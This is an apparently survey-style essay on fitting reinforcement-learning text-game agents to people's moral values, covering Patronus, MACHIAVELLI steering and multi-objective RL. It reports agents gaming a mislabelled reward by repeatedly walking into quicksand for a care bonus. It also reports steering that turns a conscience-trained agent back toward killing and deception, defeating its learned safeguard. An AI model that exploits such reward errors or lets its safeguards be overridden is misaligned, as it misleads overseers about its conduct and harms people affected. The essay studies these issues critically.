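Scoring by hand is slow, so Sagar used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model. For each act that the Jiminy Cricket annotators had marked, Sagar gave the model the annotators' description and the surrounding text from the game's source code. The prompt included a one-line definition of each foundation and instructions to score it −1 (violated), 0 (not relevant) or 1 (upheld), and to answer 0 when uncertain.

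These labels leave out severity. A murder and a slap both get −1 for care, whereas the students could give them −3 and −1. Sagar had a fair reason for dropping the annotators' severity marks, since earlier research had found them inconsistent, but most people's values surely include the view that murder is worse than slapping.

The model labelled everything three times with different random seeds, and Sagar took the majority answer. The runs agreed closely. On Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, Harm scored 0.85 and every other label scored above 0.92. But if the model answers 0 for loyalty nearly every time, its runs will agree about loyalty nearly every time, even if they disagree on the few scenes that involve it. One model with one prompt will also tend to repeat its own mistakes, so its runs can agree on wrong labels.

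A better test is whether a person agrees with the labels. Sagar checked a random sample of 150 and fully agreed with 70.7%, slightly disagreed with 10.0%, and considered 19.3% entirely wrong. These figures may overstate the labels' accuracy, since Sagar was the only judge and rated the model's answers instead of labelling the acts independently.

Across the five games, the model assigned 767 labels:

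| Foundation | Violated | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 487 (63.5%) | 31 (4.0%) |
| Fairness | 109 (14.2%) | 10 (1.3%) |
| Loyalty | 13 (1.7%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| Authority | 45 (5.9%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| Sanctity | 61 (8.0%) | 1 (0.1%) |

Sagar's names for the violations, from top to bottom, are Harm, Cheating, Betrayal, Subversion and Degradation. Nearly two thirds of all labels are Harm. Loyalty labels are rare, so the weight on Loyalty can hardly affect what an agent does.

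Some of this imbalance comes from the games, in which players mostly hurt people and take things, but the model probably added to it. The students found that nearly half of the acts in Suspect either violated or respected authority, and they scored an average of 1.9 foundations per act. Șerbănescu's counts give about 840 marked acts for Sagar's five games, so if Qwen labelled them all, it averaged fewer than one label per act and assigned authority to only about 6% of them. The games are different, but the gap is large, and Sagar also noticed that the model tends to default to care and harm.

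The labels for good deeds look worse. Sagar's percentages imply that eight acts in Zork I are labeled as upholding fairness, but the original annotators marked only one act in the whole game as good. If both counts cover the same acts, people must have marked at least seven of the eight as bad. An act can have a good side and a bad side, but seven such cases would be surprising in a game about looting.

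### From five weights to a penalty

When the agent chooses a command, it looks up the labels of the act that each candidate would trigger, as the Oracle agent does with the games' own marks. It then adjusts the Q-value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × Σ wᵢ (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ),

where the sum runs over the five foundations, wᵢ is the profile's weight for foundation i, and vice and virtue are 1 if the act has that label and 0 if not. A violation lowers the Q-value and a good deed raises it. This is an advance on HuMAL, in which praise had almost no effect.

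Sagar compares four profiles:

| Foundation | Liberal | Moderate | Conservative | Vanilla (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.262 | 0.237 | 0.195 | 0.2 |
| Fairness | 0.273 | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.2 |
| Loyalty | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.2 |
| Authority | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.215 | 0.2 |
| Sanctity | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.190 | 0.2 |

In the HuMAL example from Zork I, taking the lantern has a Q-value of 3 and leaving the room has a Q-value of 1. Without a penalty, the agent takes the lantern 88% of the time. If the theft is labeled Cheating, the liberal profile's penalty of 2.73 lowers that rate to 33%, and the conservative profile's penalty of 1.98 lowers it to about 50%. A CMPS agent that flagged the theft would almost never take the lantern. Patronus reaches the CMPS penalty of 10 only when an act violates all five foundations, so it discourages most wrongs without banning them.

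The theft would probably also have the label Subversion if the students had scored it. With that label, the penalties rise to 4.47 and 4.13, and the agents take the lantern 8% and 11% of the time. The extra label changes both agents' behaviour more than switching profiles does, and it removes most of the difference between them.

The political weights come from *Mapping the Moral Domain*, a 2011 study by Jesse Graham and colleagues. They surveyed about 35,000 self-identified liberals and conservatives, according to North-Hager's article of the same name for the University of Southern California. Sagar divided each political group's average score for each foundation by the group's total, so that the weights add up to 1. For example, *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), by Graham, Haidt and Nosek, gives earlier averages for moderate Americans of 20.2, 20.5, 16.0, 16.5 and 12.6 out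 of 30. Dividing each by their total, 85.8, gives 0.235, 0.239, 0.186, 0.192 and 0.147, close to the weights in Sagar's table.

Dividing by the total removes differences in how strongly people hold their moral concerns overall. Someone who gives all five foundations the top score and someone who gives them all the same low score both get a weight of 0.2 for each, although the first would presumably give up more points to avoid doing wrong. The weights show only which concerns matter most to a person, and the fixed factor of 10 sets the importance of morality relative to winning at the same level for everyone.

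### What the agents did

Sagar trained the agents in Zork I, Zork III, The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy, Cutthroats and Enchanter. Each started from five points in each game and trained for up to 10,000 steps, though Sagar stopped a run after 5,000 if it had not scored. Every profile therefore needed its own 25 training runs, so the thesis tests whether one method can serve different people, as Shi's does. The averages over all five games are these:

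| Agent | Completion percentage | Vices per 1% of completion | Virtues per 1% of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM with DRRN, no moral prior | 6.55 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| CMPS | 5.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Patronus, equal weights | 6.29 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Patronus, liberal | 6.43 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Patronus, moderate | 6.35 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Patronus, conservative | 5.82 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With equal weights, Patronus commits about a third as many vices as the agent without a moral prior and earns nearly as many points. CMPS makes almost a quarter less progress than the agent without a moral prior and commits no fewer vices for each percent of the game completed. This is surprising because in the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, CMPS did much less harm than that agent and made about as much progress. The results may differ because Sagar counts harm differently and averages over five games,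 which may not be representative of all 25.

For the question of personal values, the comparison among the three political profiles matters more. If the weights work, the liberal agent should do the least harm and cheat the least, and the conservative agent should do best on sanctity. Sagar reports these average totals:

| Label | Liberal | Moderate | Conservative | In the expected order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
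| Harm | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Cheating | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | No |
| Degradation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes, before rounding |
| Care | 2.07 | 2.65 | 1.84 | No |
| Care, without Enchanter | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | Yes |
| Sanctity | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes, before rounding |

The remaining totals all round to zero.

Harm is the best evidence because it is by far the most common label, but the liberal agent's total is only 10% below the conservative agent's. The formula would suggest a larger gap: if both agents had the same Q-values, the conservative agent's odds of choosing a harmful command over a harmless one would be almost twice the liberal agent's. Perhaps most of the remaining harm happens where the agent has no harmless alternative, or where the harmful command earns so many points that neither agent's penalty outweighs them.

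The weights should have affected Cheating at least as clearly as Harm, since liberals and conservatives differ more in their fairness weights than in their care weights. Yet the liberal and conservative agents cheated equally often. Sagar traces this to a sudden jump early in their training and suggests that both agents happened to reach a part of a game that involves a lot of cheating, while the moderate agent did not. This is plausible, but if luck affected the Cheating result, it could also explain why the agents fell in the expected order for Harm, since three agents would fall in any given order one time in six by chance alone.

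The result for Sanctity is even weaker because the labelled games contain only one act that upholds sanctity, in The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy. The ranking therefore reflects only how often each agent triggered that act.

### Two profiles that are nearly the same

Sagar used three seeds to label the games but reports no repeated training runs or error bars. We can still get a rough idea of the noise by comparing two of the four agents, the conservative one and the one with equal weights, because they should behave almost identically. Their weights differ by at most 0.015, and the penalty for Harm is 1.95 in one case and 2.00 in the other.

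Their completion percentages are 5.82 and 6.29, a gap of 0.47 points. The gap between the conservative and liberal agents is 0.61 points. Two agents whose values barely differ therefore show most of the apparent drop in completion from conservative values, so chance is the most likely explanation. Sagar notes that the profiles are similar but doesn't use them to judge the other differences. The same comparison for Harm would be even more useful, because it would show whether 0.79 and 0.88 are further apart than the scores from two runs with nearly the same weights.

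The four profiles already took 100 runs, so repeating every run five times would have added hundreds more. Repeating only the Zork I runs with the liberal and conservative profiles would have added far fewer.

### The quicksand in Enchanter

The totals for Care are strangely high. The moderate agent averages 2.65 acts of care per game across the five games, but only 0.0025 when Sagar leaves out Enchanter. Enchanter alone must therefore contribute about 13, presumably in every episode.

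When the player in Enchanter tries to walk somewhere dangerous, the game blocks the move and prints a warning, for example that there could be quicksand. Qwen labelled these moments as Care, apparently because giving a warning is caring. But the warning comes from the game, and the player only tried to walk into danger. Sagar thinks the label should be Harm.

The mistake affects the agents as well as the statistics. The formula adds 2.37 to the moderate agent's Q-value for walking into the quicksand. The game blocks the move, so the agent stays where it was, and the same bonus applies again. Timmerman's care agent danced for the same reason. A bonus for good deeds draws an agent to any good deed it can repeat, and policy shaping adds the bonus at every choice, no matter how often the agent has already made that choice.

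This undermines two of Sagar's more striking results. One is that the equal-weights agent ends training with a moral balance (virtues minus vices) of about +1.3, while the agent without a moral prior ends at −2.7. Almost all of those virtues come from Enchanter. Leaving out Care would lower the moderate agent's balance from about +1.7 to about −1. That is still well above −2.7, so the agents do seem to commit fewer vices, but they don't do more good than harm.

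The other result is a *Pareto front*, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one value without doing worse on another. Sagar plots completion against moral balance and finds the moderate agent, the liberal agent and the agent without a moral prior on the front. The moderate agent has the best moral balance, but it also exploited the labelling error more than any other agent.

Without Enchanter, the equal-weights agent still commits only 0.02 vices per percent of completion, compared with 0.06 for the agent without a moral prior. This is the most solid of Sagar's results, though it too is limited because the same labels steer the agent and determine its score. If Qwen missed a betrayal, the agent isn't penalized for it and the score doesn't include it. CMPS has to predict from the command alone which acts the labels will count against it. The Oracle agent would have been a fairer comparison,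 since it also uses the labels directly.

Șerbănescu dealt with this problem in 2023 by steering the agents with the students' scores and evaluating them with the original marks. Sagar could also have evaluated agents with the original marks. These do not separate betrayal from theft, but they would show whether the agents behave better by a standard that did not come from Qwen.

### Do liberals and conservatives judge acts this way?

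Even if the labels were perfect and Sagar had repeated every run, the liberal agent would represent liberals only if their questionnaire scores predicted how they judge particular acts. Respondents mostly answer questions about principles, such as how relevant it is to their moral thinking whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. One respondent may picture a child being rude to a parent and another a soldier disobeying an officer. An agent in a game has to decide on specific acts, such as whether to walk past a guard or open a desk.

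Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, tested judgements of this more concrete kind. In their first experiment, they asked 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons to read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and say which was worse. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another man punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. The experiment used 74 descriptions, each showing a violation of one foundation.

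People at opposite ends of the political spectrum ranked the 74 acts in much the same order. Strong liberals and strong conservatives differed on care, loyalty and authority in the direction the theory predicts, but those differences explained very little of how people judged the acts. In a second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared items from the questionnaire in the same way, and people on the left and right agreed much less. These results directly challenge *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), an influential paper that found the two groups weighted the foundations differently.

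If Blumenau and Lauderdale are right, a liberal's agent and a conservative's agent should behave very similarly in most scenes, and the small gaps in Sagar's results would not be a failure. But that similarity would also make political profiles a poor test of whether an agent can adapt, because an average over thousands of people hides most of what is distinctive about any one of them. Two individuals with sharply different weights would test the method harder, as Timmerman's single-foundation agents did.

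They also found that the foundation an act violates explained only 31% of the variation in how bad Americans considered the acts, and 38% for Britons. Most of the variation was between acts that violate the same foundation. Patronus treats such acts alike because Qwen's labels don't record severity. Restoring the annotators' severity marks might therefore bring the agents closer to people's judgements than any adjustment of the five weights.

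The labels also leave out who gets hurt. Liberals see a wide gap in vulnerability between marginalised groups and those in power, while conservatives see vulnerability as more universal, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*. So two people could care equally about harm and still disagree about whether robbing a rich merchant is as bad as robbing a beggar. Patronus gives both robberies the same labels, so no choice of weights can distinguish them.

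Sagar acknowledges that profiles based on American surveys may not carry over to other cultures. The thesis doesn't test the agents even with Americans who hold these values, whereas Shi's four participants judged one another's agents. We therefore don't know whether a conservative would prefer Sagar's conservative agent to the liberal one, or could tell them apart.

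## Steering a finished agent while it plays: the MACHIAVELLI games

Sagar needed 25 new training runs for every value profile. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent once in each game, only to score points, and adjusted its choices while it played. They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, which has more games than the Infocom set and more detailed moral labels.

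### Stories with a menu

Pan and colleagues built MACHIAVELLI in 2023 from 134 text games that work like choose-your-own-adventure books and together contain more than 572,000 scenes. The player reads a scene and picks from a short menu instead of typing a command, so an agent needs no language model to propose commands. Any two agents in the same scene have the same options, so any difference in their behavior there comes from how they choose.

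In a scene that Swoboda and Lauwaert quote, a hunter called Renfrew is aiming his rifle at the player when an ally distracts him. The player can shoot Renfrew, grab the rifle or sweep his legs. Eliminating Renfrew is one of the game's achievements, so an agent trained to score points will tend to shoot. Some achievements reward the wrongdoing itself, such as "Kill a Wish", which a player earns by being very mean to a child.

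The labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including killing, stealing, deception, spying and unfairness. They also record how much power the player gains and whether the player's actions make other characters worse off. Unlike the Jiminy Cricket marks, these labels separate trespassing from lying. However, the violation total is a count of the scenes in which the player does something wrong, so it doesn't reflect how serious each violation is.

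*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that each choice always leads to the same next scene, and that researchers take an action's labels from that scene. Shooting Renfrew therefore counts as killing only if he dies in the next scene, which an agent has to guess from the menu.

According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only for points came closest to the games' goals and also behaved worst. They then trained agents with an artificial conscience, which works like the CMPS penalty. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that these agents behaved better on ten kinds of violation but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that the conscience was trained on everyday scenarios that did not clearly treat white lies as wrong, whereas white lies count as deception in MACHIAVELLI.

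### Mixing two sets of probabilities

Mujtaba and colleagues picked ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, mainly for their broad coverage of the violations, and trained a separate DRRN agent in each for 50,000 steps. For each label, they also trained a classifier, a small language model that takes a scene and one of the options and estimates whether that option involves, say, killing. They trained the classifiers on other games in the benchmark, so a new game needs no new labels.

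During play, a classifier scores every option on the menu, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that favour the options least likely to involve the vice. These probabilities form the attribute policy. The agent mixes them with its own:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_game(a) + α × P_attribute(a),

where P_game is the softmax of the Q-values and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the agent ignores the classifier, and with α = 1 it ignores the game.

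Suppose the agent faces Renfrew and we steer it away from killing. With invented numbers for the two policies, the mixture changes like this:

| Option | Game policy | Attribute policy | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot him | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Grab the rifle | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Sweep his legs | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

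Shooting him and grabbing the rifle tie at α = 0.5. Above that, the agent is more likely to grab the rifle.

A CMPS penalty applies only to actions the classifier flags, and it nearly rules them out. Mixing instead changes the action probabilities in every scene, even one where the player is only choosing a path through a forest, and it cannot rule out any action while α is below 1. If the agent is certain that shooting will earn reward, it still shoots at least half the time at α = 0.5.

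### What steering costs

Mujtaba and colleagues steered each agent away from one vice and ran it ten times. They report points as a percentage of those available and scale violations so that random play scores 100. In the steered rows below, the killing scores come from agents steered away from killing, and the deception scores come from agents steered away from deception. The other two columns are averages over agents steered away from different vices.

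| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points, unsteered | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 104 | 92 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 74 | 71 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Conscience added in training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
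| Oracle (true labels) | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

At α = 0.5, total violations fall by 62 points, which Mujtaba and colleagues present as a headline result. But this only brings violations down to the level of random play, and the agent now wins just 15.6% of game points, keeping about a fifth of its original lead over a random agent. At α = 1 the lead is gone, because the agent no longer takes game points into account.

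The loss at α = 0.2 is more surprising. The game policy still has 80% of the weight, but the agent has already lost about 60% of its lead. This is probably because mixing affects every scene. Suppose a scene has two options and the classifier has no preference between them. Even if the game policy always picks the right option, the mixed agent will pick the wrong one 10% of the time. It will get through twenty such scenes without a wrong choice only 12% of the time, and in a branching story one wrong choice can close off everything that would have followed.

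Lost skill probably explains much of the drop in violations as well. A weaker player reaches fewer of the scenes that reward crime, and it may reach a bad ending before it can do much harm. The best evidence is that when Mujtaba and colleagues steered the same agents towards vices at α = 0.8, total violations were about 110, also far below 162. Agents steered away from vices at the same α scored 96. I think the gap between the two, about 13 points before rounding, is the better estimate of how much the direction of steering matters for overall conduct.

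Steering has a much larger effect on the particular vice it targets. At α = 1, an agent steered away from killing kills half as often as a random player. On the same scale, where a random player scores 100, the score for planning or wishing harm falls to 47, but the score for unfairness falls only to 90. For physical harm, the paper gives both 62 and 91 at this setting and doesn't explain the difference. Someone with one strong objection, such as to killing, could therefore get an agent that does it much less often, though the agent would play no better than chance.

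The agent trained to have a conscience plays much better than the steered agent, winning 27.7% of the points with 106 violations, compared with 19.2% for the steered agent with the same number. Reaching this level of conduct lowers the score by 2 percentage points with training and by more than 10 with steering. Mujtaba and colleagues stress that their agents commit fewer violations than the trained one, which is true from α = 0.4 upwards, but the improvement is small and their agents lose a large share of their points to achieve it.

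At least two things could explain why the conscience lowers the agent's game score less than steering does. It penalises only the actions it flags, and because it is present during training, the agent can learn routes on which the penalty seldom matters. Applying the penalty to a finished agent only during play would separate the two explanations. If the smaller loss comes mostly from leaving harmless scenes alone, steering could be made to lower the score much less without any retraining. For now, steering's main advantage is that a different α takes effect at once, without new training runs.

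These averages hide large differences between games. The unsteered agent's killing score averages 162 across the ten games, with a standard deviation of 190, so a few games that reward violence heavily probably account for most of it. The improvement at α = 0.5 and α = 1 is statistically significant for most labels, but not for stealing, spying or trespassing, though ten games may be too few to detect an improvement in those.

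Mujtaba and colleagues also write that their agents behave better than language-model agents. They used LLaMA 2 7B for this comparison, a small model from 2023 that won 12.8% of the points, which is hardly better than chance. We can therefore learn little about current models from the result.

### Accuracy when vices are rare

The classifiers are right 88.8% of the time on average, but this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. For killing and trespassing, the test games contain nearly 100 options with the vice and almost 20,000 without it, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right more than 99% of the time for these vices.

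Such a classifier would be useless for steering, so Mujtaba and colleagues trained theirs to miss as few real cases as possible. Their classifiers catch 89.6% of real cases but also raise many false alarms, which lowers their average F1 score to 24.4%. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) The published scores imply that about 11% of the alarms for killing are correct, compared with about 1% for unfairness, the vice that steering reduces least.

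False alarms do less damage here than in CMPS because softmax compares the options within a scene. If the classifier gives all three ways of dealing with Renfrew the same high score, the scores cancel out. But the scores are rarely equal, so in a scene where nothing is at stake, the attribute policy follows whatever small differences the classifier happens to produce.

Better classifiers would improve conduct but wouldn't recover the lost points. The Oracle agent reads the true labels and still scores only 13.1%, because it also ignores the score. It doesn't avoid every killing either, since in some scenes every option involves a violation.

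### Less killing, more lying

Steering an agent away from killing may also change its other behavior. Mujtaba and colleagues measured this with rank correlations between the scores for different vices across their steered agents. Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and the pursuit of power tend to rise and fall together. Deception and spying tend to rise when the others fall.

They attribute this to how the games' writers write the player's choices. A player who needs to get past a guard might be able to kill the guard or tell a lie, but will rarely have a blameless option that works as well. An agent that avoids the killing therefore lies. The trade-off was stronger when they steered agents towards vices than away from them.

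Some of the positive correlations come from how the labels are defined. Annotators who marked a killing also had to mark physical harm, so an agent that stops killing lowers its physical harm count unless it hurts people more in other ways. The correlation between killing and stealing is more informative, since neither label implies the other.

For personal values, the negative correlations matter more. Suppose one pacifist hates lying almost as much as violence, and another is certain that lying to save a life is right. Both would ask for less killing, and a single setting would give them the same agent, one that lies to avoid killing. The first pacifist would have to ask for less deception too. Most players don't know how vices trade off in a particular game, which they would need to know to choose their settings sensibly.

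### Steering towards vice, and the case for limits

The same method can make an agent behave worse, even one that learned to behave well. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agents with a conscience towards killing, the killing score rose from 102 to 163, about the same as for agents that never had a conscience. Deception rose from 98 to 162, well above the score for agents that never had a conscience. Unfairness did not rise. Steering does not always work equally well in both directions. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which tested language models in bargaining games, steering a model towards altruism worked better than steering it away.

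Mujtaba and colleagues count this as an advantage. Developers may have trained an agent to avoid the wrong things, and in some settings people may want conduct that others would forbid. This is easy to accept in a game, since many people enjoy playing a villain. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that a horror film director and a parent worried about what children watch need different answers about violent content. It also warns that people can misuse personalisation to get around safety limits.

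But the result also means that a conscience learned in training is no safeguard against whoever controls the agent during play. Someone has to separately enforce any limits on what people can ask for.

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tiers of limits on personalisation. The law rules out the worst uses, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own rules, and users decide the rest. No tier can override the one above it. The paper is about chatbots, but the scheme would fit any agent that acts for a person. The paper also mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may personalise a system as they like provided they harm nobody else. That principle would allow the agent to shoot Renfrew, because he is fictional and shooting him harms no real person.

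Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* for a stricter minimum standard. They say every AI system should be factually accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to people's values only within those limits, because many common preferences do harm. Where bribery is common, for example, an assistant that adapted to local custom would help people pay bribes and so help keep the custom going.

The obvious reply is that somebody has to choose the safety limits. *Positive Alignment* (2026) objects that these limits usually contain unacknowledged values and assume that cultures agree about harm when they do not. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how AI should behave. Only 11% mentioned guardrails. Of those, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed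 feelings, in some cases because a system had flagged their own fiction. One respondent wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the model refused to help with the role-play.

Kazeev and Phan try to meet this objection by choosing standards that researchers can check against something other than approval. This works well for accuracy, since forecasts turn out right or wrong whatever people think of them. It works less well for lawfulness because, as they acknowledge, some laws are unjust and some governments require false statements.

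I think the reply works against limits on what happens in a story but mostly fails against limits on what an agent does to real people. The horror director and the parent can each have the agent they want without settling their disagreement. But if someone's agent lies to a customer or a neighbour, the person it lies to never chose that setting. The label "deception" covers both lies in a story and lies to real people, so a limit based on MACHIAVELLI's vices would be too strict for games and might still be too loose outside them.

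The mixing formula also can't enforce a limit by itself, because it only lowers an option's probability. A real limit has to remove the option from the menu before mixing, which requires a classifier with few false alarms. If we removed every option that the killing classifier flags, about nine in ten of the removed options would involve no killing, and players would have the same complaint as the people whose fiction was flagged.

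### From single vices to a person's values

None of these experiments tried to match an agent to a particular person's values. Each agent had one vice to avoid or pursue, and α set how strongly. Killing at α = 0.8 might suit someone's values, but Mujtaba and colleagues did not look for such a person or ask anyone to judge the agents.

To steer on several vices at once, the method averages the attribute policies with equal weights. This can go badly wrong when vices conflict. Suppose the only options are to kill the guard or to lie. The killing classifier's policy might give killing 5% and lying 95%, and the deception classifier's policy the reverse. Their average is 50% each, so at α = 1 the agent kills the guard as often as it lies, which matches hardly anybody's values. With a weight of 0.8 on killing and 0.2 on deception, the agent would kill the guard 23% of the time, which is better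 but still alarming.

Averaging the classifiers also weakens the steering on each target. With α = 0.5, steering on deception alone lowers its score to 79, and steering on non-physical harm alone lowers that score to 89. Steering on both together gives scores of 88 and 98, because each classifier has half as much influence. With all ten violations, each would have a tenth as much.

Mujtaba and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work. Adding them to the formula would be easy, as Sagar's penalties show. It would be harder to find out how much a given person minds spying compared with trespassing, and to check that the resulting agent suits that person better than an agent built for someone else.

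The classifiers may also be poor at detecting differences between people. Mujtaba and colleagues discarded cases from the training data when the crowdworkers disagreed about them. This makes sense for a label like killing, where disagreement usually means someone made a mistake. But people who disagree about whether a choice was unfair may simply have different ideas of fairness, and a classifier could have learned about those differences from the discarded cases.

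Two studies of language models come closer to real value profiles, though neither involves a game. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has a model score possible answers on six moral foundations and pick the answer nearest to a target profile. A target can be high on care and middling on authority, for instance, but the researchers drew the targets at random. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) adapts written advice to the Schwartz profiles of 152 real people. Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to steer towards in that study. An agent trained for points in these games pursues those values without steering.

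## One policy that takes value weights as its input

Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents whose training on the games had not included anyone's objections. Sagar included them but trained new agents for every set of weights. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* can include everyone's objections in a single round of training. The agent learns about each value separately, and the network takes a person's weights as input along with the description of the scene.

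### A separate reward for each value

An ordinary agent receives one number after each action. A multi-objective agent receives a *reward vector*, a list with one number per value. Its Q-values are lists too, and each entry estimates the future total for one value. The person supplies a weight for each value, and the weights add up to 1. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives a score for each action:

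w · Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a).

Suppose a vault holds treasure, but the only way out is to rob its guard. In this invented example, entering the vault is worth 10 in points and −6 in honesty, and walking past is worth 4 and 0. The −6 comes from the robbery a few moves later, since entering the vault is not itself dishonest. If a player sets weights of 0.8 for points and 0.2 for honesty, entering scores 6.8 and walking past scores 3.2, so the agent enters. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the scores are −1.2 and 1.2, so the agent walks past.

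Researchers have long argued about whether the vector is necessary. Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. Vamplew and Foale (2021) replied that one number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, and that building general AI on it risks unsafe or unethical behaviour. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends their argument to *pluralistic alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems serve people with different values.

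One person with fixed weights doesn't need a reward vector, because we could combine the rewards into a weighted sum beforehand and train an ordinary agent on that. Keeping the rewards separate is useful here because the weights are unknown during training or differ between people.

### Learning from routes found for somebody else

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced *Envelope Q-learning*, a method for training such a policy. The network takes the state and the weights as input and returns a vector of Q-values for each action. Before each episode, the program draws weights at random, and the agent plays as if for a person with those weights.

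Robbing the guard earns the same points and does the same damage to honesty whoever the agent is playing for, so the program can store a move made under one set of value weights and train on it again under many others. The agent can learn what robbery leads to while playing for someone who doesn't mind it, then use that knowledge when playing for someone who objects to it.

The method's name comes from how it updates the Q-values. An ordinary update adds the reward just received to the best estimate for the next state, given the current weights. Envelope Q-learning also looks at the estimates for other weights:

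(a\*, w\*) = the action a′ and weights w′ that maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

target = r + δ Q(s′, a\*, w\*),

where s′ is the next state, r is the reward vector and δ discounts later rewards. The person's own weights w still do the scoring. The other weights w′ only supply candidate routes.

Suppose the current player weights points at 0.6 and honesty at 0.4, and the network's best estimate for this player from the next room is (7, 1), a score of 4.6. While playing for somebody else, the agent found a route from the same room worth (6, 6), which the current player would score at 6. An ordinary update would keep using the first estimate until the agent happened to try the other route under similar weights, whereas the envelope update uses (6, 6) at once.

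Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update leads to Q-values with the best achievable score for every set of weights. In practice, they can't search all possible weights at each step, so they search a random sample, and a neural network only approximates the Q-values. They also gradually shift the training objective from predicting the whole vector accurately to mainly getting the weighted score right, because training only to predict the vector is difficult when the front has many separate solutions.

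They tested the method in four small domains. One was a tree with 64 leaves, each holding a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients. The agent chooses left or right at every fork to reach the fruit that best suits the given weights. Its scores fell short of the best possible by 0.6% on average, compared with 1.6% for a network that used the ordinary update. Both did worse with 128 leaves. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five rewards (distance, time, survival, coins and defeated enemies), the average score over random weights was 321 with the envelope update and 163 without it, though the results varied a lot between runs.

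An experiment with restaurant bookings is more relevant to personal values than these averages. Users differ in how much weight they give to a successful booking compared with a short conversation, and Yang and colleagues changed only these weights. As the weight on success rose, so did their agent's success rate, while agents trained for a single objective behaved the same throughout.

Yang and colleagues also tried to recover weights that the agent hadn't been given. They kept the trained network fixed and searched for the weights that earned the most reward on a new task. In the fruit tree, 15 episodes were usually enough to put at least three quarters of the weight on the right nutrient. The search did worse in Mario. They made five versions of the game, each rewarding just one of the five objectives, and after 100 episodes the right objective had the largest weight in only three. In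 the version that rewarded defeating enemies, the search put most weight on coins. They describe these results as good alignment with the true preferences, which seems generous for Mario. Perhaps an agent that collects coins also defeats plenty of enemies, in which case the mistake may have lost little reward.

The method is still used. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) sets out the same equations for autonomous networks, and the most direct attempt so far to fit one agent to a group of people with different values also uses the method for policy learning.

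### Learning what the values mean

Yang and colleagues wrote their reward vectors by hand, which is easy enough for coins and nutrients but much harder for values such as honesty. Sagar's language model labelled walking into quicksand as an act of care, so the agents kept trying to walk into it.

MORAL (Peschl and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to learn such rewards from people. It learned a reward from each of several sets of demonstrations. A person was then asked to compare pairs of behaviours, and MORAL adjusted the weights on those rewards to fit the answers. But demonstrations mostly show people acting well. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned from demonstrations may separate the best behaviour from everything else without ranking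 the rest.

Their own algorithm, SVSL-P, starts with only the names of the values. People show what each value means by comparing *trajectories*, which are records of what the agent saw and did over a stretch of play. For each pair, a person answers one question per value, such as which trajectory was more professional, and one about which they prefer overall.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Their algorithm therefore learns one reward vector for everyone and sorts people into groups, each with its own weights. A single policy serves all the groups by taking each group's weights as input.

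To learn rewards from comparisons, the algorithm uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers trajectory τ to trajectory τ′ is

P(τ over τ′) = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′)),
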